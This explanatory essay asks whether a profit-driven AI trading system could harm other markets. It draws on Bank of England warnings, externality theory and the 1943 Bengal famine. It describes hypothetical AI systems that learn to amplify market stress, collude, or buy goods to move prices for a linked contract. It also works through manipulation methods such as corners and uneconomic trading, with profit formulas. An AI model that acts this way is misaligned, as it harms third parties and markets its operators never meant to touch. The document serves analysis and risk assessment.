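# Could an AI system pursuing profit harm the wider economy through its effects on other markets?

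## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that buys and sells for profit can affect people who never deal with it, because its orders change the prices everyone else in those markets pays. Usually the effect is too small to notice. The worry is that a capable system, active in many markets at once and with profit as its only goal, could raise costs for industries unrelated to its task, and that in a severe case the damage would spread through a whole economy.

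Two imaginary cases show the forms this could take. In one, a data-centre company puts an AI system in charge of its expansion. The system buys so much copper for the project that the price rises, and builders and carmakers pay more for their wiring. In the other, an AI system manages an investment fund and holds a contract that pays out when the price of copper rises. It buys copper, stores it and waits for the price to go up, which again leaves builders and carmakers paying more. The fund may lose money on the copper, but the contract more than makes up the loss.

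In the data-centre case, the price rise is a by-product. The plan would be more profitable without it, since the system has to buy its own copper at the higher price, so a system following this plan has some reason to buy less, or more slowly. In the fund's case, the price rise is the means of making a profit. The plan loses money without it, which gives the system a reason to make the rise bigger.

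A single optimising system is one AI system, or many copies under one controller, that chooses actions in several markets to raise one total score. It has a narrow financial objective if that score counts only money, such as the value of a portfolio, and gives no weight to effects on others. A cross-market effect is a change in price or supply in one market caused by actions taken in another market, or taken to benefit a position in another market. Human fund managers may be given much the same objective, but they are also restrained by distaste for harming others, fear of prosecution and jobs that cover only one trading desk. An AI system has such restraints only to the extent that its makers and operators supply them.

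### What moves a price

A price settles where the amount sellers offer matches the amount buyers want, so a large new order moves it. Price impact is how far a purchase or sale moves the market price. Copper, for example, is an input for a carmaker, which means a good or service that a firm buys to produce something else. When an input becomes more expensive, the firm can accept a lower profit, charge its customers more, or use less of it.

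The size of the price impact depends on how readily everyone else adjusts. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or supplied when the price changes by one per cent. If a one per cent rise in the copper price brings 0.2 per cent more copper out of mines and scrapyards, the elasticity of supply is 0.2. When a new buyer arrives, the price has to rise until the extra output and the cutbacks of other buyers together free the amount the newcomer wants. That gives a rough formula:

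price rise (%) ≈ new purchases (% of the market) ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of other buyers' demand)

with the demand figure taken without its minus sign. Suppose the newcomer wants five per cent of the market. With elasticities of 0.2 and 0.3 the price rises by about ten per cent; with elasticities of 1 and 1.5 it rises by only two. One buyer therefore counts for most where a good is slow to produce and hard to replace, and the effect usually fades over the years as new mines open and manufacturers redesign their products.

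The fund's contract is a derivative, which means its value depends on the price of something else. Many derivatives are cash-settled, which means they pay money based on a market price instead of delivering goods. The holder of a cash-settled contract on copper can profit from a high copper price without needing any copper, and the contract may cover far more metal than the holder ever buys. A company's share can serve the same purpose if the company's fortunes depend on that price. Both are examples of a linked position, a holding whose value depends on a price in another market.

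### From a hedge fund to a central bank

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave an early version of the idea in Werner Herzog's 2016 documentary *Lo and Behold*. He imagines a hedge fund whose managers want their AI only to maximise the value of the portfolio. The AI could then decide to "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war". Shorting a stock means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less, and going long means buying it in the hope that its price will rise. *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016) quoted the passage before the film's release. The danger, on this account, is that the system faithfully follows a "utility function", or score, that its owners set without thinking it through, rather than that it rebels against them.

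The war in this example is a means to profit, since the shares pay off only if it breaks out. Musk did not explain how a trading program would start a war, and most of a war's harm does not come through prices. The example is more useful for showing how much a narrow financial objective leaves out.

Jonathan Hall later described a more modest mechanism in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). Hall was an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that monitors the stability of the British financial system. Hall asked whether neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules a person has written, could one day choose and carry out trading strategies themselves, and how that would affect markets. Hall called the speech an "extended thought experiment" and stressed that the risks lay in possible future systems.

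Hall imagined two such traders. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is below that. "Flo" studies the other traders to predict who will have to sell, when, and how the rest will respond. Flo's trades can push a price further from what the asset is worth. For example, if an asset is already underpriced but Flo predicts heavy selling, Flo sells too. Flo learns in a market full of other learning programs. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which rewarded actions become more frequent.

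Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt Val but are profitable for Flo, and Flo would profit more if they were larger or more frequent. At the extreme, Flo might learn that an unstable market offers the best returns, and would then amplify any shock that came from outside. This might not be visible on an ordinary day, and it could happen without anyone at the firm wanting it.

The same speech also contains the by-product version. Hall retold the story of the paperclip maximiser, in which a factory owner asks a super-intelligent system for as many paperclips as possible and it drains the world's resources to make them. Other people lose because the system takes materials they were using, but its plan does not depend on their loss. Hall's moral was that a system pursues whatever measure its reward specifies, even when that measure no longer serves its intended purpose. For a trader the measure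 is return, while the public wants a stable and efficient market.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that more autonomous AI trading models might learn that stress events raise their profits and act to make such events more likely. Models might also exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. The paper says this behaviour could emerge without the human manager's intention or awareness. It gives more space to a related risk, that many separate systems will act alike. It also explains how the harm could spread beyond financial markets, since unstable markets can make it harder or more expensive for ordinary businesses to raise money.

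The warning gave the idea official standing but added little new evidence, because Hall sat on the committee and the case still rested on reasoning about incentives. Musk, Hall and the committee also did not examine how the effect might reach the price of a physical input such as copper, so that part of the worry needs separate arguments.

Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, at the end of a term on the committee. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that these agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. But the speech treated the problem as an old one. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises its theme as delegation: people have always handed decisions to agents whose interests differ from their own. Hall asked for good governance and compliance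 with existing rules, and did not call for new ones.

### The four links

To get from a profit-seeking system to a damaged economy, four things must all be true.

1. The system can move a price. It needs enough money, or enough control over supply, relative to the size of the market and the elasticities in it.
2. Moving the price pays, or costs the system nothing on balance. Either a linked position earns more than the purchases lose, or the purchases are worth making even at the higher price.
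3. The harm falls outside the system's objective. If the score counted the losses of builders and carmakers, the plan might no longer come out ahead.
4. The harm is large and nothing checks it. It has to be big relative to the economy, and no rival, exchange, regulator or owner steps in soon enough.

The conclusion fails if any one of these fails. Musk's example assumes the system has enough power, and is almost entirely about what the system gains and an objective that gives no weight to other people. The Flo example is easier to believe because Flo needs less power. An outside shock causes most of the price movement, and the program only has to push prices further in the direction they are already going.

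Harm to other markets plausibly falls outside the objective of an AI system pursuing profit, since ordinary firms also disregard most of their effects on strangers. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about firms that might adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal on their own. The committee judged that private incentives might not lead these firms to take proper account of harm to others, such as markets becoming more prone to sharp movements.

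An AI system could also plausibly profit from destabilising a market. Hall observed that human traders have the same incentive in principle, and that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, deals with it through rules against market abuse. The need for such rules suggests that destabilising a market can be profitable. The rules also provide an existing check, though it is uncertain how laws that depend on a trader's intent would apply to a program.

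Most of the disagreement is therefore about power and scale. When the price of an input rises, its sellers earn more, so the rise is not automatically a loss to the economy. Even a real loss in one industry may be small relative to national output.

### How far autonomous trading has spread

A system that only advises people cannot move a price by itself, so it matters how many firms have given AI the authority to trade. Firms have long used programs that place orders by fixed rules, and many use established machine-learning methods to improve the forecasts behind those rules. A system that works out the strategy and then executes it would be new.

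Such systems were rare when the warnings began. Hall cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple statistical forms and only on data such as recent price trends and waiting orders. A year later the Bank of England found that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Some firms were experimenting with them, but good data were scarce in many markets, and the models could behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

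In March 2026 the committee still saw little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. The Bank of England recorded that one of the main reasons was that firms thought the risk of using systems they could neither interpret nor predict was greater than the likely gain. This is a commercial judgement, and better models could reverse it. The committee expected the risks to grow and thought adoption might at some point accelerate sharply. In June Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026).

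The most detailed figures come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for this smaller group:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
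|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, a person approving certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than nine per cent expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. They also cover only financial firms, so they would leave out a manufacturer or data-centre operator whose AI system orders copper, even though the by-product case doesn't require a trading desk.

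JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report of 13 November. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026 and found that 30 per cent used agentic AI in their operations and another 25 per cent were piloting it. The uses included some trading-related activities, and the degree of autonomy and human involvement varied, according to the local outlet HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*.

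According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of agentic AI was still limited in the functions the financial system depends on. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give these systems more authority. But in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had further shown how difficult they are to align and control. Because there are so few autonomous traders to observe, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

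## When does a price rise caused by one buyer do real harm to others?

A factory that pours waste into a river directly harms the fishery downstream. If it instead buys so much timber that local furniture makers have to pay more for theirs, it harms them only through the price. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties a pecuniary externality, and the textbook view is that it calls for no remedy. Builders who pay more for copper because a data centre has pushed up the price are in the same position as the furniture makers. If the textbook view holds for them, an AI system that raises their costs redistributes money but does no wider damage.

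### The case for calling it a transfer

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the textbook argument before attacking it. When a price goes up, each extra dollar that buyers pay is a dollar that sellers receive, so across the economy the gains and losses cancel. People also adjust by buying less or producing more. But if they were already making the best choice at the old price, a small adjustment costs them next to nothing. A carmaker that uses the most profitable amount of copper makes almost no profit on the last kilogram, so giving up that kilogram barely hurts. (This is the envelope theorem. A small step away from the top of a smooth hill loses hardly any height.)

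The price rise also does some good by prompting mines to produce more copper and leading those who value it least to do without. If the newcomer turns the copper into something worth more than the price, society gains overall even though some users lose. On this view, a builder has no more claim to protection from a data centre's demand for copper than from another builder's.

The argument holds only if buyers and sellers compete and take prices as given, prices reflect what goods really cost, and supply equals demand. The profits must also go to people whose gains and losses are being counted. If a country imports all its copper, for example, a price rise brings it no offsetting gain because the sellers are abroad.

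### A market of 100 million units

Suppose users buy 100 million units of an input each year at $10 a unit. Demand and supply are both linear, with an elasticity of 0.5 at that price, so each $1 increase leads users to buy 5 million fewer units and producers to make 5 million more. That frees 10 million units for a new buyer. If the new buyer wants 20 million, the price must rise to $12. Users then buy 90 million units and producers make 110 million.

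Users lose $190 million. They pay sellers $2 more on each of the 90 million units they still buy, a total of $180 million. They also give up 10 million units that were worth an average of $11 each to them and used to cost $10, so they lose another $10 million in benefit.

The sellers also collect an extra $2 on each of the newcomer's 20 million units, but the additional output costs them an average of $11 a unit, $1 more than the old price.

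| Effect | Change, $ million |
|---|---|
| Users pay more for 90 million units | −180 |
| Users give up 10 million units | −10 |
| Sellers receive more from users | +180 |
| Sellers receive more from the new buyer | +40 |
| Sellers' extra cost of expanding | −10 |
| Everyone except the new buyer, in total | +20 |

The newcomer's money more than covers the damage, but it goes to the sellers, and the users are still $190 million worse off.

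Whether the purchase wastes anything depends on what happens to the 20 million units. The newcomer pays $240 million for them. Providing them costs everyone else $220 million, half in production and half in the value other buyers would have got from using them. If the newcomer's project makes the units worth $240 million or more, there is no waste. A large buyer with a real use for the goods tends to buy too little, because its own purchases raise the price it pays. But a buyer that profits from the higher price might lock the units in a warehouse. If nobody ever uses them, the whole $220 million is wasted. If the buyer sells them later, much of that value is recovered, less the cost of storage and the harm to users who went short in the meantime.

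The harm also depends on the size of the purchase. If the newcomer had wanted only 10 million units, the price would have risen to $11. Users would have paid sellers an extra $95 million and lost $2.5 million in use. Halving the purchase roughly halves the transfer but cuts the lost use to a quarter, which is why small price changes count as harmless in the textbook argument.

### Prices that do not reflect costs

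This reassurance holds only if the first unit that users give up is worth almost exactly what it cost society to produce. Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that monopolies, taxes and pollution all make value and cost differ, and that price changes then affect overall welfare.

Suppose the users are manufacturers with market power who sell what they make from each unit for $4 more than it costs them to make. Each unit they give up, including the first, then costs the economy an extra $4. Giving up 10 million units therefore adds $40 million to the original $10 million loss. This added loss shrinks only in proportion to the cutback, so a smaller purchase that causes half the cutback still causes half the added loss.

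Distortions can also turn a price rise into a benefit. If a good is already taxed, people buy too little of it. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that a small tax on a close substitute then improves welfare, because it sends some buyers back to the first good. Whether a more expensive input does this kind of harm therefore depends on what people use instead.

### Risks that nobody can insure

The broader claim in the same paper is that missing insurance and imperfect information are also distortions, and that effectively every economy has them.

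Economists call markets complete when people can buy a contract for every possible turn of events, such as one that pays a builder if copper is expensive next year. To see why this matters for a price rise, take the loss to one person, which for a small rise is roughly:

loss = price rise × net amount bought × value of an extra dollar to that person

Total purchases equal total sales, so a price rise gives sellers as much money as it takes from buyers. If an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, the gains and losses cancel out and the price rise is a pure transfer. Complete markets meet this condition in the sense that matters here, because people trade insurance until they all put the same relative value on a dollar in a year when copper is expensive and a dollar in a year when it is cheap. Without that insurance, those relative values can differ from person to person.

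For example, suppose expensive years and cheap years are equally common. In an expensive year, a builder is so short of cash that a dollar is worth three cheap-year dollars to him, while to a mine owner it is worth one. If a price rise moves $1 million from the builder to the mine owner, the builder loses the equivalent of $3 million in cheap-year dollars and the mine owner gains $1 million, so together they are $2 million worse off. Both would prefer an arrangement that held the price down in expensive years and had the builder pay the mine owner $2 million in cheap ones, which would leave each better off by the equivalent of $1 million.

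Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) made the point with an example in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1985) proved the general theorem in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations When the Asset Market Is Incomplete*. They showed that in almost every economy of this kind, a planner could make everyone better off by slightly reshuffling the assets people already hold and letting prices adjust. The comparison with the market is fair because the planner gets no insurance contracts that the market lacks. The planner's only advantage is accounting for how everyone's choices together move prices, which each trader ignores.

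*Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete* (Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues, 1990) extended the result to firms' investment choices, which are closer to the data-centre case. It showed that a planner could make all consumers better off by redirecting firms' investment and arranging fixed payments between people in advance. This result needs at least two goods, because with only one there is no relative price to change. Peter Diamond had shown in 1967 that a stock market could allocate investment efficiently when there is only one good.

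None of this proves that a large new buyer does harm. The theorems show that the market outcome could be improved, but not by how much or in which direction. Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, broke the effect into three parts: how differently people value an extra dollar, who is buying and who is selling, and how far the price moves. The first two can each change the direction of the effect, so Dávila and Korinek describe its direction as "anything goes". For example, if the sellers are poor farmers and the buyers are rich companies, a price rise can bring money to the people who need it most.

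A carmaker can insure against a rise in the price of copper by buying a futures contract that fixes next year's price today, but a firm with access to such a hedge may still not buy it. *Risk Sharing Externalities* models entrepreneurs who could insure against bad times but often don't, because bad times hurt everyone else too and nobody will provide the cover cheaply. Their risky finances then make other people's incomes more volatile, which raises the price of insurance further.

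### How a sound firm can fail

Borrowing limits can turn a transfer into a real loss. Suppose a manufacturer uses one per cent of the 100-million-unit market and cannot raise its own prices. Its share of the users' loss is $1.9 million a year, of which only $100,000 comes from using less. If it was earning $5 million a year before debt payments and owes its lenders $4 million, the price rise cuts its earnings to $3.1 million, $900,000 less than it owes.

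The business is still worth running, since it brings in more than it costs to operate. It would survive if it had savings, a hedge or a bank willing to wait for repayment. Without any of these, it defaults, even though the waste in its own market was small compared with the money that changed hands.

When a manufacturer goes bankrupt, the economy loses output if the factory closes or passes to someone who gets less out of it. If a competitor buys the factory and runs it just as well, the owners and lenders lose money but production continues. Dávila and Korinek assume, in most of their cases, that the borrowers make the best use of the equipment. Output in their model therefore falls when borrowers have to sell it at a low price to whoever has cash, which economists call a fire sale.

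Forced sales can also hurt firms that were not in trouble. Suppose banks lend up to 60 per cent of the value of a factory. If several manufacturers sell their factories at once and the value of another firm's similar factory drops from $10 million to $8 million, that firm can borrow $1.2 million less. Buyers who get factories cheaply gain what the sellers lose, but nobody gains the borrowing capacity that other firms lose. Dávila and Korinek call this a collateral externality and find that, unlike a transfer, it generally does not cancel out. Its size depends on how badly firms need the credit, how closely their borrowing limits follow asset prices, and how far those prices fall.

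Their model starts from a fall in the price of equipment, so it applies to a rise in the price of copper only if the rise squeezes enough firms to force them to sell equipment. The same paper also warns that distress does not prove inefficiency. If firms could insure fully in advance and their borrowing limits did not depend on prices, a planner could not improve the outcome, even if fire sales were very large. The harm from one buyer's price impact is therefore likely to be greatest in industries with heavy debts, thin margins and equipment that outsiders cannot use well.

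### Bengal, 1943

In the 100-million-unit market, the $10 million of lost use is the amount above the old price that users would have paid for the units they gave up. This measure counts people's needs only to the extent that they can pay to meet them. If the good is rice and the people who cut back are labourers with no money left, the loss looks small in dollars, however hungry they are. Neither better insurance for firms nor more competition removes this problem. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and an outcome in which poor people starve can meet that definition.

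The famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, shows how severe this harm can be. More than two million people died of starvation and related diseases in 1943 and 1944, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the main cause was a collapse in what poor people could buy, and that the total food supply had fallen only slightly.

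The war had brought military building on a huge scale, and the government paid for much of it by printing money. Soldiers, factory workers and people employed on war projects had more to spend on food. Most farm labourers' wages, which had reflected decades of fairly stable prices, rose far more slowly than the price of rice.

According to records from around Bolpur, a small town in western Bengal, a day's wage for an unskilled farm labourer bought about 2.5 kilograms of rice in December 1941 but only about 0.6 kilograms in May 1943. A bare subsistence ration is roughly half a kilogram per person, so a day's wage went from feeding five people to feeding little more than one.

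Calcutta, the provincial capital and a centre of war production, was largely protected. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. Officials first tried to supply the city by buying rice at controlled prices. When that failed, they began buying at market prices in the countryside in March 1943, which Sen links to very sharp price rises there. In Bolpur the price of rice more than tripled between February and May. Prices also rose because the government had lifted wholesale price controls, farmers and traders were holding rice back, expecting higher prices, and export bans kept out rice from other provinces.

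The starvation of labourers in the countryside was an unintended by-product of the officials' purchases. The officials were trying to feed Calcutta, and expensive rice made that harder.

The rise in rice prices also hurt people who sold other things. As rural families spent what they had on rice, they stopped buying fish, milk and services such as haircuts. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut in Bolpur bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941. A survey of 386 villages found that 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. Among peasants and sharecroppers, who had rice of their own, the figure was 1.3 per cent.

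### How much rice was there?

Sen used harvest figures to argue that a simple food shortage did not cause the 1943 famine. Official estimates put the 1943 rice supply about five per cent below the average of the previous five years but 13 per cent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. Sen then added wheat, allowed for population growth and excluded the extra imports that arrived late in the year, and still found that grain supply per person was about seven per cent higher than in 1941.

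Cormac Ó Gráda disputes this in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). The harvest statistics were unreliable, and a fungal disease may have destroyed more of the crop than officials realised. Bengal also had little to spare, since even a normal harvest provided fewer than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man. Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage was real, although nobody can say exactly how large it was.

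The strongest evidence that speculators did not turn a small shortfall into the Bengal famine of 1943 comes from the government's searches for hidden rice. Hoarding on that scale should have left large stocks somewhere. Search parties went through the countryside in June and through Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in August. In the countryside they found a little over 300,000 tons, less than two weeks' food for the province, and almost none of it was surplus. The Calcutta search found about a month's supply for the city. Prices also fell less after the next harvest than one would expect if traders had been releasing large hoards.

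Peasants were in trouble too, which fits a general shortage better than a crisis confined to wage earners. Land changed hands 1.7 million times in 1943, often because smallholders needed cash for food. The share of families in debt rose from 30 to 57 per cent between 1943 and 1944. Ó Gráda mostly blames the war cabinet in London, which knew of the shortfall and would not divert enough ships to import grain.

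Ó Gráda's evidence on hoarding is more direct than Sen's, because Sen inferred large withheld stocks partly from harvest figures that may have been too high. A real shortage would also have raised prices somewhat without the war boom or the official purchases, so we can't use the famine to measure what buyers alone can do.

But the shortage does not explain who died. The eastern districts suffered most, although their harvest had fallen by a smaller proportion than the west's. They normally depended on rice from elsewhere, which did not reach them. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the fall in farm output explained almost none of the difference in death rates, which he takes as partial support for Sen's approach.

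A shortage would also have made the purchases for Calcutta more dangerous. Farmers could not grow more rice before the next harvest, and people close to starvation could hardly eat less. Even a modest extra purchase would therefore raise the price sharply, and that rice would come from the people with the least money.

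## How could a system profit from moving a price?

The rising price was a nuisance for the officials buying rice for Calcutta, as it is for nearly every buyer. A system trying to profit from a price rise would face the same difficulty, because its own trades would move the price against it.

### Why pushing a price usually loses money

Take the market of 100 million units at $10 again, and suppose a system buys 20 million units in many small steps. Each million raises the price by 10 cents, so the first units cost about $10, the last about $12, and the average is $11. (The newcomer in the earlier example paid $12 for every unit because it bought them all at one price.)

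The system now holds goods with a market price of $12 and seems to have made $20 million. It has to sell to collect that profit, and its sales push the price down. If the price slides from $12 back to $10 during the sale, the system receives $11 on average and breaks even before fees. If the price drops to $10 as soon as the buying stops, the system loses $20 million.

In financial markets, impact grows more slowly than the size of the order. Researchers call the pattern the square-root law:

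price move ÷ typical daily price move ≈ c × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

where c is a constant, usually not far from one. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this on records of every account that traded the liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019. They estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 if the law holds and 1 if impact is proportional to size. Across 2,299 sets of stock data the average was 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for a small bias in the method. The constant c averaged 0.84, so an order for one per cent of a day's volume moved the price by about eight per cent of a typical day's movement.

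The average exponent was also close to 0.5 across 1,293 individual traders, which suggests that the law does not depend much on who is trading. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same exponent for Apple shares. These measurements cover share orders and provide little evidence about the price impact of holding a warehouse of copper for months. For physical goods, this section continues to assume that impact is proportional to size, as in the 100-million-unit market.

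### When buying and reselling can pay

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, asked when a trader with no inside information could expect to profit from a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that leaves the trader holding nothing. They divided a trade's price impact into a temporary part, which affects only that trade, and a lasting part, which changes the starting price for later trades. They proved that if the market always reacts to trades in the same way, ruling out profitable round trips requires the lasting part to be proportional to the size of the trade. The temporary part can take many other forms.

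They proved this by showing how to exploit any other pattern. Suppose a share costs $100 and each trade permanently moves the price by a number of dollars equal to the square root of the number of shares traded. Buying one share raises the price by $1, but selling four at once lowers it by only $2. A trader buys eight shares one at a time, paying $101 for the first, $102 for the second and so on up to $108, for $836 in total. The trader then sells four at $106 a share and four at $104, and receives $840. The profit is $4, and with 12 shares it would be $18. If every share moved the price by $1 in either direction, the two groups of four would sell at $104 and $100 a share, and the trader would lose $20.

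The square-root law alone does not show that manipulation is profitable, because it describes how far the price moves while someone carries out a large order, and part of that movement can fade afterwards. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) gives an example of a market in which impact grows more slowly than order size, but round trips still cannot make money because other traders always push back against the price change. Other models with non-proportional impact do allow a profit, though *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) points out that the best strategy may still be not to trade.

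*A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (2025) gives a short proof that a trader can't profit from moving the price over a round trip if the impact is proportional to trade size. The gains and losses from lasting impact cancel exactly, whatever the order of the trades, leaving only the cost of trading.

That protection disappears if the market's reaction changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a good starts at $10 and each unit bought raises the price by $1 in the first two periods, but trades in the third don't move the price. A trader who buys one unit in each of the first two periods pays $11 and then $12, and can sell both for $12 each in the third, making $1. Doubling the size of every trade quadruples the profit. A patient system could look for markets that are thin when it buys and busy when it sells.

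With several assets, ruling out profit from moving prices also requires that buying asset A move the price of asset B by exactly as much as buying B moves the price of A. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl that breaks this condition, each purchase of A raises A by $1 and B by 50 cents, while each purchase of B raises only B, by $1. Sales have the opposite effects. A trader buys three units of B, then eight of A, then sells the B and finally the A. The trades in A lose $8, but the trades in B earn $9 because buying A raised the price of B by $4 before the trader sold it, leaving a net profit of $1.

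*Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2016) found significant imbalances of this kind among government bonds on an electronic trading platform, but the gap between buying and selling prices kept simple strategies from profiting. That gap is less of an obstacle to someone with a large enough position in B, whose gain can be much bigger for the same cost of trading A.

### What a linked position changes

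Suppose the system already holds a cash-settled contract on 20 million units. For each unit, the contract pays $1 for every dollar by which the price ends above $10. The system buys some of the good, waits for the contract to pay out, and resells at $10. Its profit depends on four quantities:

- k, the price impact per unit bought
- x, the number of units it buys
- D, the size of the linked position
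- b, the sensitivity of that position, meaning how much each unit of it gains when the price rises by $1

The purchase raises the price by kx, so the linked position gains bDkx. The system pays on average kx/2 too much for each of its x units, so it loses kx²/2 on the goods:

profit = bDkx − kx²/2

For small purchases the gain is always larger than the loss, because the first units cost hardly more than they will sell for later. Each further unit adds bDk to the gain and kx to the loss, so the system should stop buying when these two amounts are equal, at x = bD.

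In the example, D is 20 million, b is 1 and k is $0.10 per million units. The best purchase is 20 million units, which raises the price to $12. The system gains $40 million on the contract and loses $20 million on the goods, for a net gain of $20 million. The seller of the contract pays the $40 million. If the price stayed at $12 for a year, users of the good would also lose the $190 million worked out earlier, which is not included in the system's score.

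With no linked position, D is zero and every purchase loses money, so the profit comes from raising the price. Price impact, normally a cost to the buyer, becomes a source of income. The most profitable purchase yields kb²D²/2, which doubles if the market is twice as easy to move and quadruples if the contract is twice as large. Small purchases would be even more effective under the square-root law. If 20 million units raised the price by $2, the first million would raise it by about 45 cents, compared with 10 cents if the impact were proportional to the amount bought.

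The plan is risky because unrelated news could lower the price by $2 before the contract pays out. The system would then lose its gain on the contract, but would still have paid for the goods.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2021), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, call such purchases uneconomic trading and argue that they resemble both fraud and the use of market power. A system scored on the value of its whole portfolio could find such a trade without being told to, just by searching for the highest total.

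The linked position may be a holding of the same asset. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) shows that for an investor who already owns a large amount, buying more and reselling it at a loss pays off if the lasting price rise, multiplied by the existing holding, is at least as large as the cost of the trades. A system scored on the market value of its holdings would benefit from the higher price without needing to sell any of them. *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close* (Onur and Reiffen, 2018) describes evidence that human fund managers have done something similar, buying more of the shares they already held in the last hour of a quarter to improve their reported returns.

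### Getting rid of the goods

The $20 million profit depends on reselling at $10, but the resale could go better or worse than that. The table shows the same 20-million-unit purchase under three assumptions about the resale.

| What the price does after the contract pays | Average resale price | Loss on the goods, $ million | Net profit, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $12, then slides to $10 as the system sells | $11 | 0 | 40 |
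| Returns to $10 and is unaffected by the sales | $10 | 20 | 20 |
| Returns to $10, then falls to $8 as the system sells | $9 | 40 | 0 |

A physical good is probably closest to the last row. The price was $12 only because the system was taking units off the market. When it stops buying, the price returns to $10, and when it sells the units back, there are more than users want at $10.

The system can still make money by buying less. The profit is now bDkx − kx², which is largest when the system buys 10 million units, half as many as before. The price rises to $11 and the contract pays $20 million. The system buys at an average of $10.50 and sells at an average of $9.50, so it loses $10 million on the units and nets $10 million overall. It could also sell just two million units a year, which would lower the price by only 20 cents at a time, but it would have to pay for up to ten years of storage.

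### Corners

A trader has a corner when they control enough of a good's available supply to dictate its price. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, explains how traders create one with futures contracts that require delivery. By the time the contracts expire, the sellers must either deliver the good at a named place or buy their contracts back. If one buyer holds contracts for more than the nearby supply and insists on delivery, the sellers have to bring in goods from further and further away. This makes delivery more expensive, so they will pay more to get out of their contracts.

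Suppose a system holds contracts to buy 10 million units at $10 each and demands delivery of half of them. If the last of those units costs the sellers $12 to bring in, they will pay up to $12 a unit to buy back the contracts for the other five million, which earns the system up to $10 million. But the system also receives five million units in a place that now has far too many. It makes money overall only if it can sell them for more than $8 each on average.

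Traders call this last step "burying the corpse". A manipulator can make it easier by agreeing fixed-price sales in advance, or by keeping the goods to help corner the next contract. A system that also ran data centres might use the copper itself. Human traders attempted corners despite the difficulty of selling out. Pirrong counted 124 corners and similar squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921.

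Jarrow (1992), in *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes*, showed that a trader large enough to move prices could sometimes profit without risk, under reasonable assumptions about how prices behave. The paper also gives conditions that rule this out. Pirrong considers riskless profit too narrow a definition of manipulation, because many trades that distort prices are risky. For example, if a trader who has cornered a market demands too high a price, more goods may arrive than expected, and the losses can be ruinous.

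Selling at the higher price is easier if other investors misunderstand why the price rose. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) showed that a speculator with no special knowledge can profit only by buying and selling shares, provided other investors think the speculator might know something they don't. They may take heavy buying as a sign of good news and keep the price up while the speculator sells. An AI system with a record of good forecasts could benefit from the same mistake, because others would have reason to follow its trades.

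### Contracts that pay in cash

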